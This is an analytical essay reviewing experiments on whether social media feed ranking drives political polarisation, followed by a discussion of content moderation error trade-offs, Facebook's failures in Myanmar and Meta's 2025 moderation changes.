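In 2018 Christopher Bail and colleagues published a Twitter experiment testing whether hearing from political opponents brings people closer together, as it should if echo chambers divide them. They paid Democrats and Republicans to spend a month following an automated account that shared messages from the other side. Republicans became substantially more conservative. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

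Ro'ee Levy's 2021 experiment on Facebook seemed to show the opposite. Levy offered people subscriptions to news outlets from the other side, and two months later those people felt less hostile towards the opposing party. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the two results and notes that Levy's participants received posts from news outlets. A news report may be easier to accept than a politician's attack. The experiments also differed in what they measured, since Bail and colleagues asked about policy, while Levy found a change in feelings but none in political opinions. Seeing opposing posts could therefore make someone's views firmer and also improve their opinion of people who disagree.

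A later test, *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, found few "boomerang" effects, in which an opposing message pushes people further towards their own side. The boomerang effect that Bail and colleagues found is therefore probably not typical. But neither experiment suggests that more contact between the parties will reliably reduce their differences over policy.

### The 2020 election experiments

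The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. University researchers designed them with Meta's staff, and Meta paid for recruitment and data collection. The researchers say in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation* that Meta had no power to censor findings. Andrew Lensen, a computer scientist quoted in the same piece, objects that outside academics had to trust Meta to supply the data faithfully.

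Three of the experiments altered people's feeds from late September to late December. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). The same team removed reshared posts from other users' feeds. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed users fewer posts from sources that shared their politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

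| Change to the Facebook feed | What people then saw | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 15% more political content, 69% more from untrustworthy sources, 43% less uncivil content | No significant change |
| No reshared posts | Nearly 20% less political content, less than half as much political news, 31% less from untrustworthy sources | No significant change |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Like-minded sources fell from 54% to 36% of the feed | No significant change |

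In all three experiments, affective polarisation changed by less than 0.03 standard deviations, although the new feeds did affect people in other ways. Participants with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than those with the usual one. IDDP's *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), a summary from an institute at George Washington University, reports that people who stopped seeing reshared posts also knew less about the news.

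The chronological feed showed users less incivility, which might calm them, but more politics and more unreliable sources, which might do the opposite. A result near zero could mean that none of these changes affects attitudes or that their effects cancel out.

Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, with 23,377 participants, is the most direct test of the echo chamber theory. Facebook's software had scored every user from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and pages and groups by their audiences. In the treated group's feeds, the researchers demoted all posts from sources on the participant's own side, including posts unrelated to politics. The average participant in the comparison group saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while the average treated participant saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Posts from sources with no clear leaning filled most of the freed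 space, and the share from the other side rose only from 21% to 28%.

Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. They also ran 272 tests for effects in particular groups, such as people with extreme views or little digital literacy, and found none.

But politics makes up little of what people see on Facebook. In the chronological-feed experiment, 13.5% of posts were political. If the same share applied here, only about seven of the 51 like-minded posts that disappeared each day were political. Participants could also still watch partisan television and talk to the same friends. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it because they thought it unethical to risk polarising people. They point out that adding such content might do more harm than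 removing it does good.

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024) describes another experiment, in which some of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the vote. Deactivation reduced their participation in politics, mainly online, but hardly changed their affective polarisation. Leaving Facebook may have reduced support for Donald Trump, though the effect did not reach the significance threshold set in advance.

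Earlier research had suggested a larger effect. In a 2018 experiment, people who left Facebook for a month scored 0.16 standard deviations lower on an index of political polarisation. However, the index included a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Leaving Facebook changes what news people see, and without that question the effect was half as large and no longer significant. The index's two measures of affective polarisation did not change significantly.

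### Meta's emergency changes and the size of the null results

In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues challenged the chronological-feed study in a letter to *Science* titled *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* After the election, Meta had temporarily changed Facebook's ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The comparison group, which kept the algorithmic feed, therefore saw less misinformation than it would have seen at other times. Bagchi and colleagues warned that readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

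This is a strong objection to treating the 69% rise in untrustworthy content as typical, but it weakens the finding on attitudes less. The study assigned feeds at random, and both groups lived through the same election, so the comparison is valid for those months. But it compares a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm. If Facebook's ordinary ranking polarises people more than the emergency version did, this study could not have detected the difference.

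Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, concluded that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change people's attitudes, and said they did not know why. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, went further, saying the results added to evidence that social media does little to cause harmful affective polarisation.

A rough calculation supports their caution. American affective polarisation rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or 0.026 a year. Suppose feeds had added 0.02 a year, about three quarters of that rate. If a three-month break spared people a quarter of a year's increase, it would lower their polarisation by 0.005 standard deviations. The Meta experiments were too small to detect that. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* similarly reports that, in its writers' experience of product testing,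 briefly changing one source of information rarely shifts attitudes that people consider important. The 2020 results therefore rule out a quick cure, but not an effect that builds up over years.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that changed the feed's content in a more targeted way. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The researchers worked without X's permission. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed and sent it to a language model, which looked for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content. These included hatred of the other party, support for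 political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A political post counted as hostile if it matched at least four of the eight.

The experiment ran in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. After three days of ordinary browsing, the extension altered treated participants' feeds for seven days. In one trial, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed. In a parallel trial, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics. Each trial had its own comparison group.

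| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger, on a 100-point scale, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, on a 100-point scale, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

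Piccardi and colleagues compare the shifts in warmth to about three years of change in American attitudes. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so it is unlikely that many adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

Feelings moved in opposite directions by similar amounts in the two trials, which is good evidence that hostile posts affect them. The size of the effect is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the trial with fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the estimate. The changes in anger and sadness had faded by the final survey. Beckwith says in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the change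 in warmth lasts. If it disappears within a week, the comparison with three years of national change is misleading.

The participants also saw more politics than many users do. The researchers accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and on average about a third of the posts participants saw were political. About one post in ten was hostile. The experiment would have changed much less in the feed of someone who uses X to follow football.

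The trials also did not test X's own algorithm against an alternative. They measured the effect of deliberately moving hostile posts, so they do not show how many such posts engagement ranking adds. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Engagement-based ranking might therefore promote hostility mainly by promoting political posts.

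The 2024 version found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version, people whose feeds demoted hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts. Demoting hostile posts probably reduces engagement somewhat, though less than removing toxic posts did in Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' experiment on Facebook.

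### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own algorithm. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people finished the study. Before it began, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure both the effect of switching the algorithm on and the effect of switching it off.

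The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more engagement, more conservative views or, in the last row, stronger partisanship and affective polarisation.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Seeing the investigations of Trump as unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 (not significant) |
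| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news views combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 20% of those who stayed on it thought the criminal investigations of Trump were unacceptable, compared with 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was viewed negatively by 33% of those who stayed and 41% of those who switched. Most of the change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

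X's algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from about 15% to 17%, in line with audits that found a rightward tilt. It had a much larger effect on news, cutting posts by news organisations from 27% of the feed to 11%. Posts by political activists rose from 22% to 27%. People may have moved to the right because they saw more conservative activists, less reporting, or both. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests that more radical voices fill the space that traditional media leave. If so, the same algorithm could push people to the left in a country where the most active and polarising voices are on the left.

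### Why switching it off did nothing

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts users start following while the algorithm is on. The algorithm shows them accounts they don't follow, and they follow some of them. Those accounts stay in their feed when they return to the chronological setting.

The data offer some support for this. Of the people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The chronological feeds of those who switched also contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who stayed, though this figure comes from the small number of participants who let the researchers record their feeds. Switching the algorithm off did not change whom people followed.

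However, the change in following looks too small to explain the whole pattern. If only the extra 3.7% of people had a lasting change in their views, they would have to move by 0.12 ÷ 0.037, or more than three standard deviations, to produce the average effect. Hardly any media experiment has changed people that much. Others who already followed a conservative account may have added more, which would spread the effect across more people. People may also keep opinions they have formed, whichever accounts they follow.

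Gauthier and colleagues inferred that the effect lasts by comparing two groups with different histories, rather than by switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. A direct test would move users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks, switch them back and survey them again a few months later.

The positive result comes from the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed. They had opted out of the algorithmic feed, which was the default. They were slightly older than the other participants, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. Giving more weight to those who resembled the algorithmic feed's users did not change the result, but weighting can't account for traits the researchers didn't measure. For example, people who want control over their feed may react differently when they lose it. Many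 of these participants had probably also seen the algorithmic feed before they opted out, so they can't represent people who have never used X.

Even so, the overall shift is unlikely to be due to chance. If the algorithm had no effect, the probability of a shift at least that large would be 0.4%, and the combined measure guards against picking one lucky result from many questions. The experiment is good evidence that X's algorithm changed some users' political views in 2023, but it does not show how much the algorithm has changed the views of the three quarters who were already using it.

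### How null and positive results can both be right

The experiments' results are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Switching a whole algorithm on or off did not change affective polarisation on Facebook, Instagram or X. Gauthier and colleagues did find changes in opinions about policies and current events, which are less tied to identity than party loyalty is. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, calls their findings complementary to Meta's.

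Meta's researchers did measure opinions on issues, however, and found no change in those either. Their results may differ from those of Gauthier and colleagues because Meta only took the ranked feed away from people who had used it for years. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they did that. Meta did not test switching people to the ranked feed, and could hardly have done so on Facebook, where almost everyone already had it.

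Only Piccardi and colleagues changed feelings towards the other party, and they changed the number of hostile posts people saw far more than Meta's researchers did. Before the intervention, their participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. The intervention cut the hostile posts by 91%, or about 15 a day, while Nyhan and colleagues removed only about one uncivil post a day. The two categories differ, since a polite call to overturn an election would count as antidemocratic but not as uncivil, but the gap is large enough to matter. Ranking that targets hostility may therefore affect people's feelings when changing only the order or source of posts does not, as the modest gains in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge also suggest.

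Timing could also explain some of the difference. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people during a week of treatment and the day after it. Meta's surveys came weeks or months into the experiment, when people could have grown used to their new feeds. If hostile posts irritate people for only a few days, both results would be correct. Researchers could test this by keeping hostile posts out of people's feeds for several months and surveying them throughout.

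A result from Facebook in 2020 may also be weak evidence about X in 2024, because the platforms differ. Politics fills much more of the feed for X's active political users than for typical Facebook users, and Meta and X made different decisions about what to demote.

Experiments on individual feeds also do not measure how ranking might affect what parties and publishers produce, as Clementson argues, or what people hear from friends who use a feed.

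### Polarisation without ranking

Some researchers doubt that ranking is the main problem. American affective polarisation had been rising for two decades before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, it grew most in the groups least likely to use the internet. Feeds can't have started the trend, though they may have added to it since then.

The sociologist Petter Törnberg has proposed that digital media divide people through sorting, in which disagreements on different issues line up with party. In a small town, a hunter and a vegetarian might belong to the same church and vote for the same party. They disagree about meat but have enough in common to stay friends. Online, each meets thousands of people from elsewhere and learns that hunters vote one way and vegetarians the other. As they adjust to people like themselves across the country, their differences start to line up with party,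 and soon they disagree about nearly everything. In Törnberg's 2022 model, this happens even though every conversation makes the two people in it more alike.

This reverses the echo chamber theory, because the damage comes from contact with the wider world instead of isolation from it. It would also explain why a chronological feed changed nothing, since that feed still connects people across the country. But the evidence for the mechanism is a model, and the mechanism is difficult to test. The deactivation experiment found no drop in affective polarisation after six weeks, which might count against it. A defender could reply that sorting takes years and affects whole societies, so one person's six-week absence would make no difference. The same reply could be used to defend the theory that ranking causes polarisation.

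Contact could also divide people if they react against views very different from their own, as Bail and colleagues' Republicans seemed to do. Araújo (2026), in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, simulates people whose opinions run from −1 to 1 and who move away from opinions that are too distant. Once they have split into two equal camps, the share of posts each person sees from the other camp is

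cross-camp share = *E*(*d*) ÷ (*E*(0) + *E*(*d*)),

where *d* is the distance between the camps and *E* is how readily the platform shows posts from that distance. With the camps at −0.5 and 0.5, *d* is 1. A platform that ignores opinions shows 50% of posts from the other camp, one that favours similar opinions shows about 2%, and one that seeks controversy shows nearly 100%. The more people see of the other camp, the faster the camps move apart. The feed that creates echo chambers therefore divides people most slowly at this distance.

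The result depends on the assumption that distant opinions repel people. When Araújo removes this assumption, the model produces the familiar ranking, in which the feed that favours similar opinions preserves echo chambers and the one that ignores opinions reduces divisions. Araújo describes the evidence for repulsion as mixed, and laboratory experiments have found little sign of it. The model is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for predicting what a real platform would do.

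### Larooij and Törnberg's simulated platform

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built an artificial social network with 500 users, each played by the language model GPT-4o-mini. They based the users on people in the American National Election Studies, including their ages, incomes, religions and party loyalties. The simulation ran for 10,000 steps, during which users wrote posts about news stories, reposted other users' posts and decided whom to follow.

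The network soon developed familiar problems. About 92% of follows were between users on the same side. The top tenth of users had 75% to 80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan users also had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems can arise without recommendation algorithms, because people repost what provokes them and reposts bring new followers to the most provocative users.

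They then tried six remedies, including these four:

- A chronological feed spread attention much more evenly. The most-followed user had 56 followers on average, down from 203. But the feed didn't make users follow more people from the other side, and it strengthened the link between partisanship and influence.
- Showing more posts from the other party had little effect, because users went on engaging mostly with their own side.
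- Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning lowered the share of same-side follows from 92% to 87% and weakened the advantage of partisan users. It also concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts.
- Hiding follower and repost counts hardly changed the structure of the network.

The simulation does not fully support the conclusion that the problems arise without algorithms. In the basic version, half of each user's timeline consisted of posts from strangers, and the software favoured posts with many reposts, which makes it a simple engagement-based recommender. Inequality fell sharply when the researchers replaced this with a chronological one, so the ranking caused much of it. The separation by party supports their argument better, since it persisted under every remedy.

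Larooij and Törnberg also measured networks rather than attitudes. A simulated user who follows only Republicans may be in an echo chamber, but the simulation doesn't show whether that user comes to dislike Democrats. The correlation of 0.11 between partisanship and follower numbers is also weak, since partisanship explains only about 1% of the differences in follower numbers. In one of the five runs, the correlation was close to zero.

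The simulated users may not behave like people. A language model given a profile labelled "Republican" may act out a stereotype by not following Democrats whom a real Republican would follow. The model has also learned from posts on real platforms, where engagement ranking had already influenced what people wrote. The simulation may therefore reproduce effects of ranking that its designers meant to leave out. Two other language models produced the same general patterns, but they could share these faults. Larooij and Törnberg call the findings a starting point and warn that such simulations are hard to check against reality.

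*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), co-written by researchers at Meta, compared 13,835 simulated users with human participants in a similar experiment. Adding verified news to the feed raised engagement with news in both groups, by similar amounts once the researchers adjusted for how much news each had received. This is encouraging for predicting clicks, but clicking on a news story is a much simpler reaction than changing one's mind about a party. A harder test would be to simulate the experiments on X and check whether the artificial users feel more warmly toward their political opponents when hostile posts disappear, and whether they move to the right when the algorithm is turned on but don't move back when it is turned off.

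## Who decides what is removed or demoted

The law requires social media companies to remove certain material, but for most posts the company itself writes the rule, looks for violations, chooses the penalty and hears the appeal.

### From rule to appeal

*A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (Human Rights Myanmar, 2026) explains that Meta's rules, called Community Standards, forbid some speech that international law protects. International law distinguishes speech that states must leave alone, speech they may restrict and speech they must prohibit, such as incitement to violence against an ethnic group. Under the UN's Rabat Plan of Action, the distinction depends on the political context, the speaker's standing and intent, the content, how far it spread and how likely it is to lead to harm. The political context matters because an insult that is merely offensive elsewhere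 can be dangerous in a country where soldiers are burning the villages of the people it describes.

Companies find violations through users' reports and classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. Each company chooses a threshold, and its software flags every post that scores above it. Hateful language often relies on allusion, which a classifier can miss when it is given only one comment. *The Golden Circle* (Gupta, Kozlowska and Than, 2022) cites research in which classifiers detected hate speech better when they were also given the author's screen name, the whole comment thread and the news article under discussion.

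Human reviewers decide some of the flagged cases. Many of these reviewers are low-paid workers in developing countries, and Gupta and colleagues note the psychological harm of screening flagged material. Meta uses language models to take posts out of the review queue when it is sure they break no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a test in which newer language models were better than the company's existing software and reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities. Meta expects to need less human review over the next few years.

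A company can remove a post, demote it, label it, cut off its advertising income or ban its author. Demotion suits doubtful cases because a wrongly demoted post can still reach some readers. Facebook (2018) described demoting some posts in Myanmar while reviewers were still examining them. But authors may never learn that a company has demoted their post, in which case they can't appeal.

An author who appeals gets a second decision from the same company. A few cases go on to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions and recommend policy changes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), by the end of 2025 the company had responded to 326 recommendations and committed to implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it could. This figure is a poor guide to the Board's influence because it includes promises to explore, which are easy to keep.

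### The trade-off between two kinds of error

When violations are rare, even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent posts. In this invented example, users write 10 million posts, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, break a rule. A classifier that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts would flag 9,000 violations and 99,900 innocent posts.

- Violations caught: 10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000
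- Violations missed: 1,000
- Innocent posts flagged: 9,990,000 × 0.01 = 99,900
- Share of flags that are right: 9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 99,900) = about 8%

About eleven of every twelve posts the classifier flags have broken no rule, because only one post in 1,000 breaks a rule. If one post in ten did, 91% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

Human review helps, but it is expensive and imperfect. At 30 seconds a post, checking every flagged post would take about 113 eight-hour shifts. If reviewers judged 95% of the flagged posts correctly, they would remove 8,550 violations and 4,995 innocent posts, so more than a third of the removals would still be mistakes.

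The company can also move the threshold, which exchanges one kind of error for the other. The figures in this table are also invented.

| Threshold | Violations caught | Violations missed | Innocent posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 97%, wrongly flags 4%) | 9,700 | 300 | 399,600 | 2% |
| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 9,000 | 1,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
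| High (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.05%) | 6,000 | 4,000 | 4,995 | 55% |

A low threshold for removing or demoting posts protects people who are threatened or insulted, but it disadvantages people who post. Many people belong to both groups. For example, a member of a minority who quotes a slur to condemn it may have the post removed by a classifier meant to protect minorities. A low threshold also suits advertisers, who prefer to keep their ads away from hateful posts, and governments that want to remove unlawful posts or silence their critics.

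A low threshold for removing or demoting posts costs the company money in reviewers' wages and reduces engagement. In an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent on Facebook. Gupta and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, add that engineers seek promotions and bonuses, and that companies do not reward them for reducing harm. A high threshold costs the company less money unless the posts it leaves up cause a scandal.

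Better software reduces both errors but doesn't determine where the threshold should be. Suppose *p* is the probability that a post breaks the rule, *H* is the harm of leaving a violation online and *C* is the harm of removing an innocent post. Removing the post does less expected harm when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*).

If leaving up a post that breaks the rules does as much harm as removing one that doesn't, a company should remove posts that are more likely than not to break the rules. If leaving up a violation does nine times as much harm as a wrongful removal, the company should remove any post with more than a 10% chance of being a violation. People who argue about moderation often agree on how accurate the software is but disagree on how much harm each mistake does. Wrongly demoting a post does less harm than wrongly removing it, so a company can justify demotion on weaker evidence.

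Company statistics can leave out the violations a classifier misses. In October 2020 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that Facebook had found about 94% of the hate speech it took down before any user reported it. An internal document from 2019 estimated that Facebook acted on only about 2% of the hate speech on the platform. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) points out that both figures can be true. For example, if users write 10,000 hateful posts and the company removes 200 of them, having found 188 of those before anyone reported them, the first figure is 94% even though the company removed only 2% of the hateful posts.

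### Myanmar: growth without moderators

Facebook had about 20 million users in Myanmar by mid-2018 but no staff or offices there, according to the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) it commissioned from BSR, a non-profit organisation. Many users were new to the internet, and a United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that for most of them Facebook was the internet. In August 2017 the army began what it called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Soldiers killed and raped civilians and burned villages, and hundreds of thousands of people fled to Bangladesh.

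Facebook had been warned three years earlier. In July 2014 a false rumour that two Muslim tea shop owners had raped a Buddhist employee spread online, and the nationalist monk Wirathu shared it on his page. Two people died in four days of riots in Mandalay. The authorities tried repeatedly to reach Facebook and, when they failed, blocked the site in the city. Amnesty International reports that the company then had a single Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, based in Dublin.

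Accounts conflict on how many Burmese-language reviewers Facebook had by 2018. Facebook told American legislators that it had added dozens in two years, while one investigation counted five Burmese speakers in April 2018. *Update on Myanmar* (Su, 2018) gives Facebook's own figure of more than 60 by June, which is still only one reviewer for roughly 330,000 users.

User reports could not make up for the shortage. Su, a product manager at Facebook, writes that over 90% of phones in Myanmar used a font system called Zawgyi, which could not properly display Facebook's help pages because they were written in Unicode, the global standard. Many people therefore couldn't read the instructions for reporting a post. Automated detection was also weak. Of the hate speech Facebook removed in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2017, it had found only 13% before users reported it. That share rose to 52% by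 the second quarter of 2018 and, Facebook says, to 63% by the third.

The United Nations mission reported a Facebook post that called a human rights defender a traitor for supposedly helping the mission's inquiry. Commenters urged people to kill him. Facebook replied four times that the post did not break its rules. The company removed it several weeks later, after the mission went through a personal contact, but at least 16 copies were still online months afterwards. Amnesty International, which reproduces the mission's account, also interviewed a Rohingya man who said he had reported posts more than 100 times without result.

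People in Myanmar told BSR that Facebook's Community Standards were mostly fine but poorly enforced. When Facebook stepped up enforcement in 2018, wrongful removals became more common. Victoire Rio, a digital rights specialist quoted in Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy*, saw an increase in errors in the third quarter. Most reviewers worked in Ireland and Malaysia, and many had not lived in Myanmar since its people came online.

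### What ranking did in Myanmar

Facebook's automated moderation in Burmese was barely working in 2017, so the problem in Myanmar was too little of it. Hou and Green's description of the attacks there as a result of "AI-assisted social media content moderation" therefore doesn't fit the evidence well. They also link the attacks to echo chambers, which fits poorly too. One Rohingya refugee told Amnesty International that he began to see far more hatred of his people after adding friends from other ethnic groups, the reverse of an echo chamber.

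Much of the anti-Rohingya hatred on Facebook came from an organised campaign. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, 2024) examined 43 pages active between July and December 2017. The UN investigators concluded that the army had secretly run a network of pages that could reach millions of people (The Star, *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech*, 2024). Pages with that many followers would have had a large audience even in a chronological feed.

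Amnesty International argues that Facebook's ranking nevertheless made the campaign much more effective, and that moderators can't keep up with posts that the company's software promotes. It quotes a Facebook employee who wrote in 2019 that virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement were "a significant part of why these types of speech flourish". Opinio Juris' legal commentary *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) likewise argues that removing posts can't be enough while ranking promotes hateful ones.

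This is plausible, because hateful posts in Myanmar drew strong reactions. One post by a well-known meteorologist, warning of invaders and a common enemy, received 47,000 reactions and nearly 10,000 shares. But nobody outside the company knows how many people saw that post because of ranking, and how many saw it because they followed him or a friend shared it. The employee was writing about Facebook as a whole. The 2018 change that favoured comments and reshares came too late to contribute to the violence of 2017, although Facebook was already ranking posts by engagement by then.

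The most direct test came after the military coup of 2021, when the campaign group Global Witness found that, after a simple search, Facebook recommended pro-military content that broke its own rules. The material included a poster offering a $10 million bounty for a young woman, "dead or alive". This shows that the recommender could spread incitement, but not how much it had done so four years earlier.

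Hatred can also spread without any ranking. In a letter to Zuckerberg, activists in Myanmar described chain messages on Facebook Messenger that warned Buddhists of attacks by Muslims and Muslims of attacks by Buddhists. The messages reached the whole country, and the activists linked them to at least three violent incidents. A chronological feed would not have stopped them, because Messenger delivers what people send. Amnesty International cites a study of the Rwandan genocide, which found 65% to 77% more killings in villages that received a radio station's propaganda than in those that didn't. Radio has no recommender, but the study supports the claim that mass propaganda can lead to killing.

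The United Nations mission called for an independent investigation of how far Facebook posts had led to violence. In its detailed findings, it described the link between hate speech and real-world acts as more than circumstantial. BSR wrote that the relationship was "not fully understood" and advised Facebook to study how hate speech spread in Myanmar. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) calls BSR's assessment anodyne. Facebook paid for the assessment and provided some of the information BSR relied on, though BSR kept editorial control. BSR's caution about cause was still reasonable. The failure of moderation is well documented, but the army planned and carried out the attacks, and the contribution of ranking, though likely, has not been measured.

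### Meta's changes in 2025

In January 2025 Meta loosened its content moderation. It ended its US fact-checking programme and said its automated systems would concentrate on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. It also relaxed its hate speech rules to allow some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it had banned.

Under Meta's old fact-checking programme, outside fact-checkers chose claims from material that Meta had identified, then investigated and rated them. According to PolitiFact, one of the partners, Meta then reduced the distribution of posts rated false and notified people who had shared them. Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reports that the company also stopped reducing the spread of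 misinformation in the US.

Meta's main reason for the change was that it had been removing too much content. Joel Kaplan, its head of global policy, wrote that "mission creep" had made the rules too restrictive, and Zuckerberg said fact-checking had led to too many mistakes and too much censorship. He conceded that the change would let through more "bad stuff", according to Christian Daily's *Meta to remove 'biased' fact-checking with new user-based moderation system*. Critics suspected that Meta wanted to please Donald Trump, who was about to return to office. They also objected that people would now have to see abuse and report it before Meta acted.

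Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by more than 75%. About 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct worldwide at the end of June 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). But as Social Media Today points out, a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes even if its judgement doesn't improve.

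Removals did fall sharply. Human Rights Myanmar compiled Meta's worldwide figures for Facebook.

| | Second half of 2024 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Removals for hateful conduct | 12.2 million | 2.5 million |
| Share found before users reported it | 95% | 66% to 74% |
| Removals for violence and incitement | 11.5 million | 1.4 million |
| Share found before users reported it | 98% | 71% to 81% |

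If one in ten removals for hateful conduct was wrong in both years, mistakes would have fallen 80%, from 1.22 million to 250,000, with no gain in accuracy. On the same assumption, avoiding every mistake in the first year would still have left about 11 million removals, so most of the drop in removals must have another cause, such as looser rules, less searching or fewer hateful posts. Meta first published worldwide accuracy figures in late 2025, so outsiders can't check whether its accuracy has improved since 2024.

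Meta tracks harm by publishing estimates of prevalence, the share of content views that go to material that breaks its rules. Prevalence stayed about the same in most categories, but Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* and Meta's later reports show an exception for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
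|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06% to 0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19% to 0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers who label the samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15% to 0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20% to 0.21% | Real-world events |

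Prevalence roughly tripled, from about one view in 1,500 to one in 500. Some of the increase comes from the changes in labelling, and Meta has since begun using AI to measure prevalence, so the first and last figures aren't strictly comparable. Prevalence doesn't measure harm from posts that the new rules allow, because views of an insult no longer count once a company stops banning it. It also excludes false claims that broke no rule but that fact-checkers used to rate, so it can't show the effect of ending the fact-checking programme.

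Outside estimates are more alarming. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported in June 2026 that threats and hate speech had risen fourfold since the change, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. The group's researchers also point to users' greater exposure to political content, so looser moderation may explain only part of the rise.

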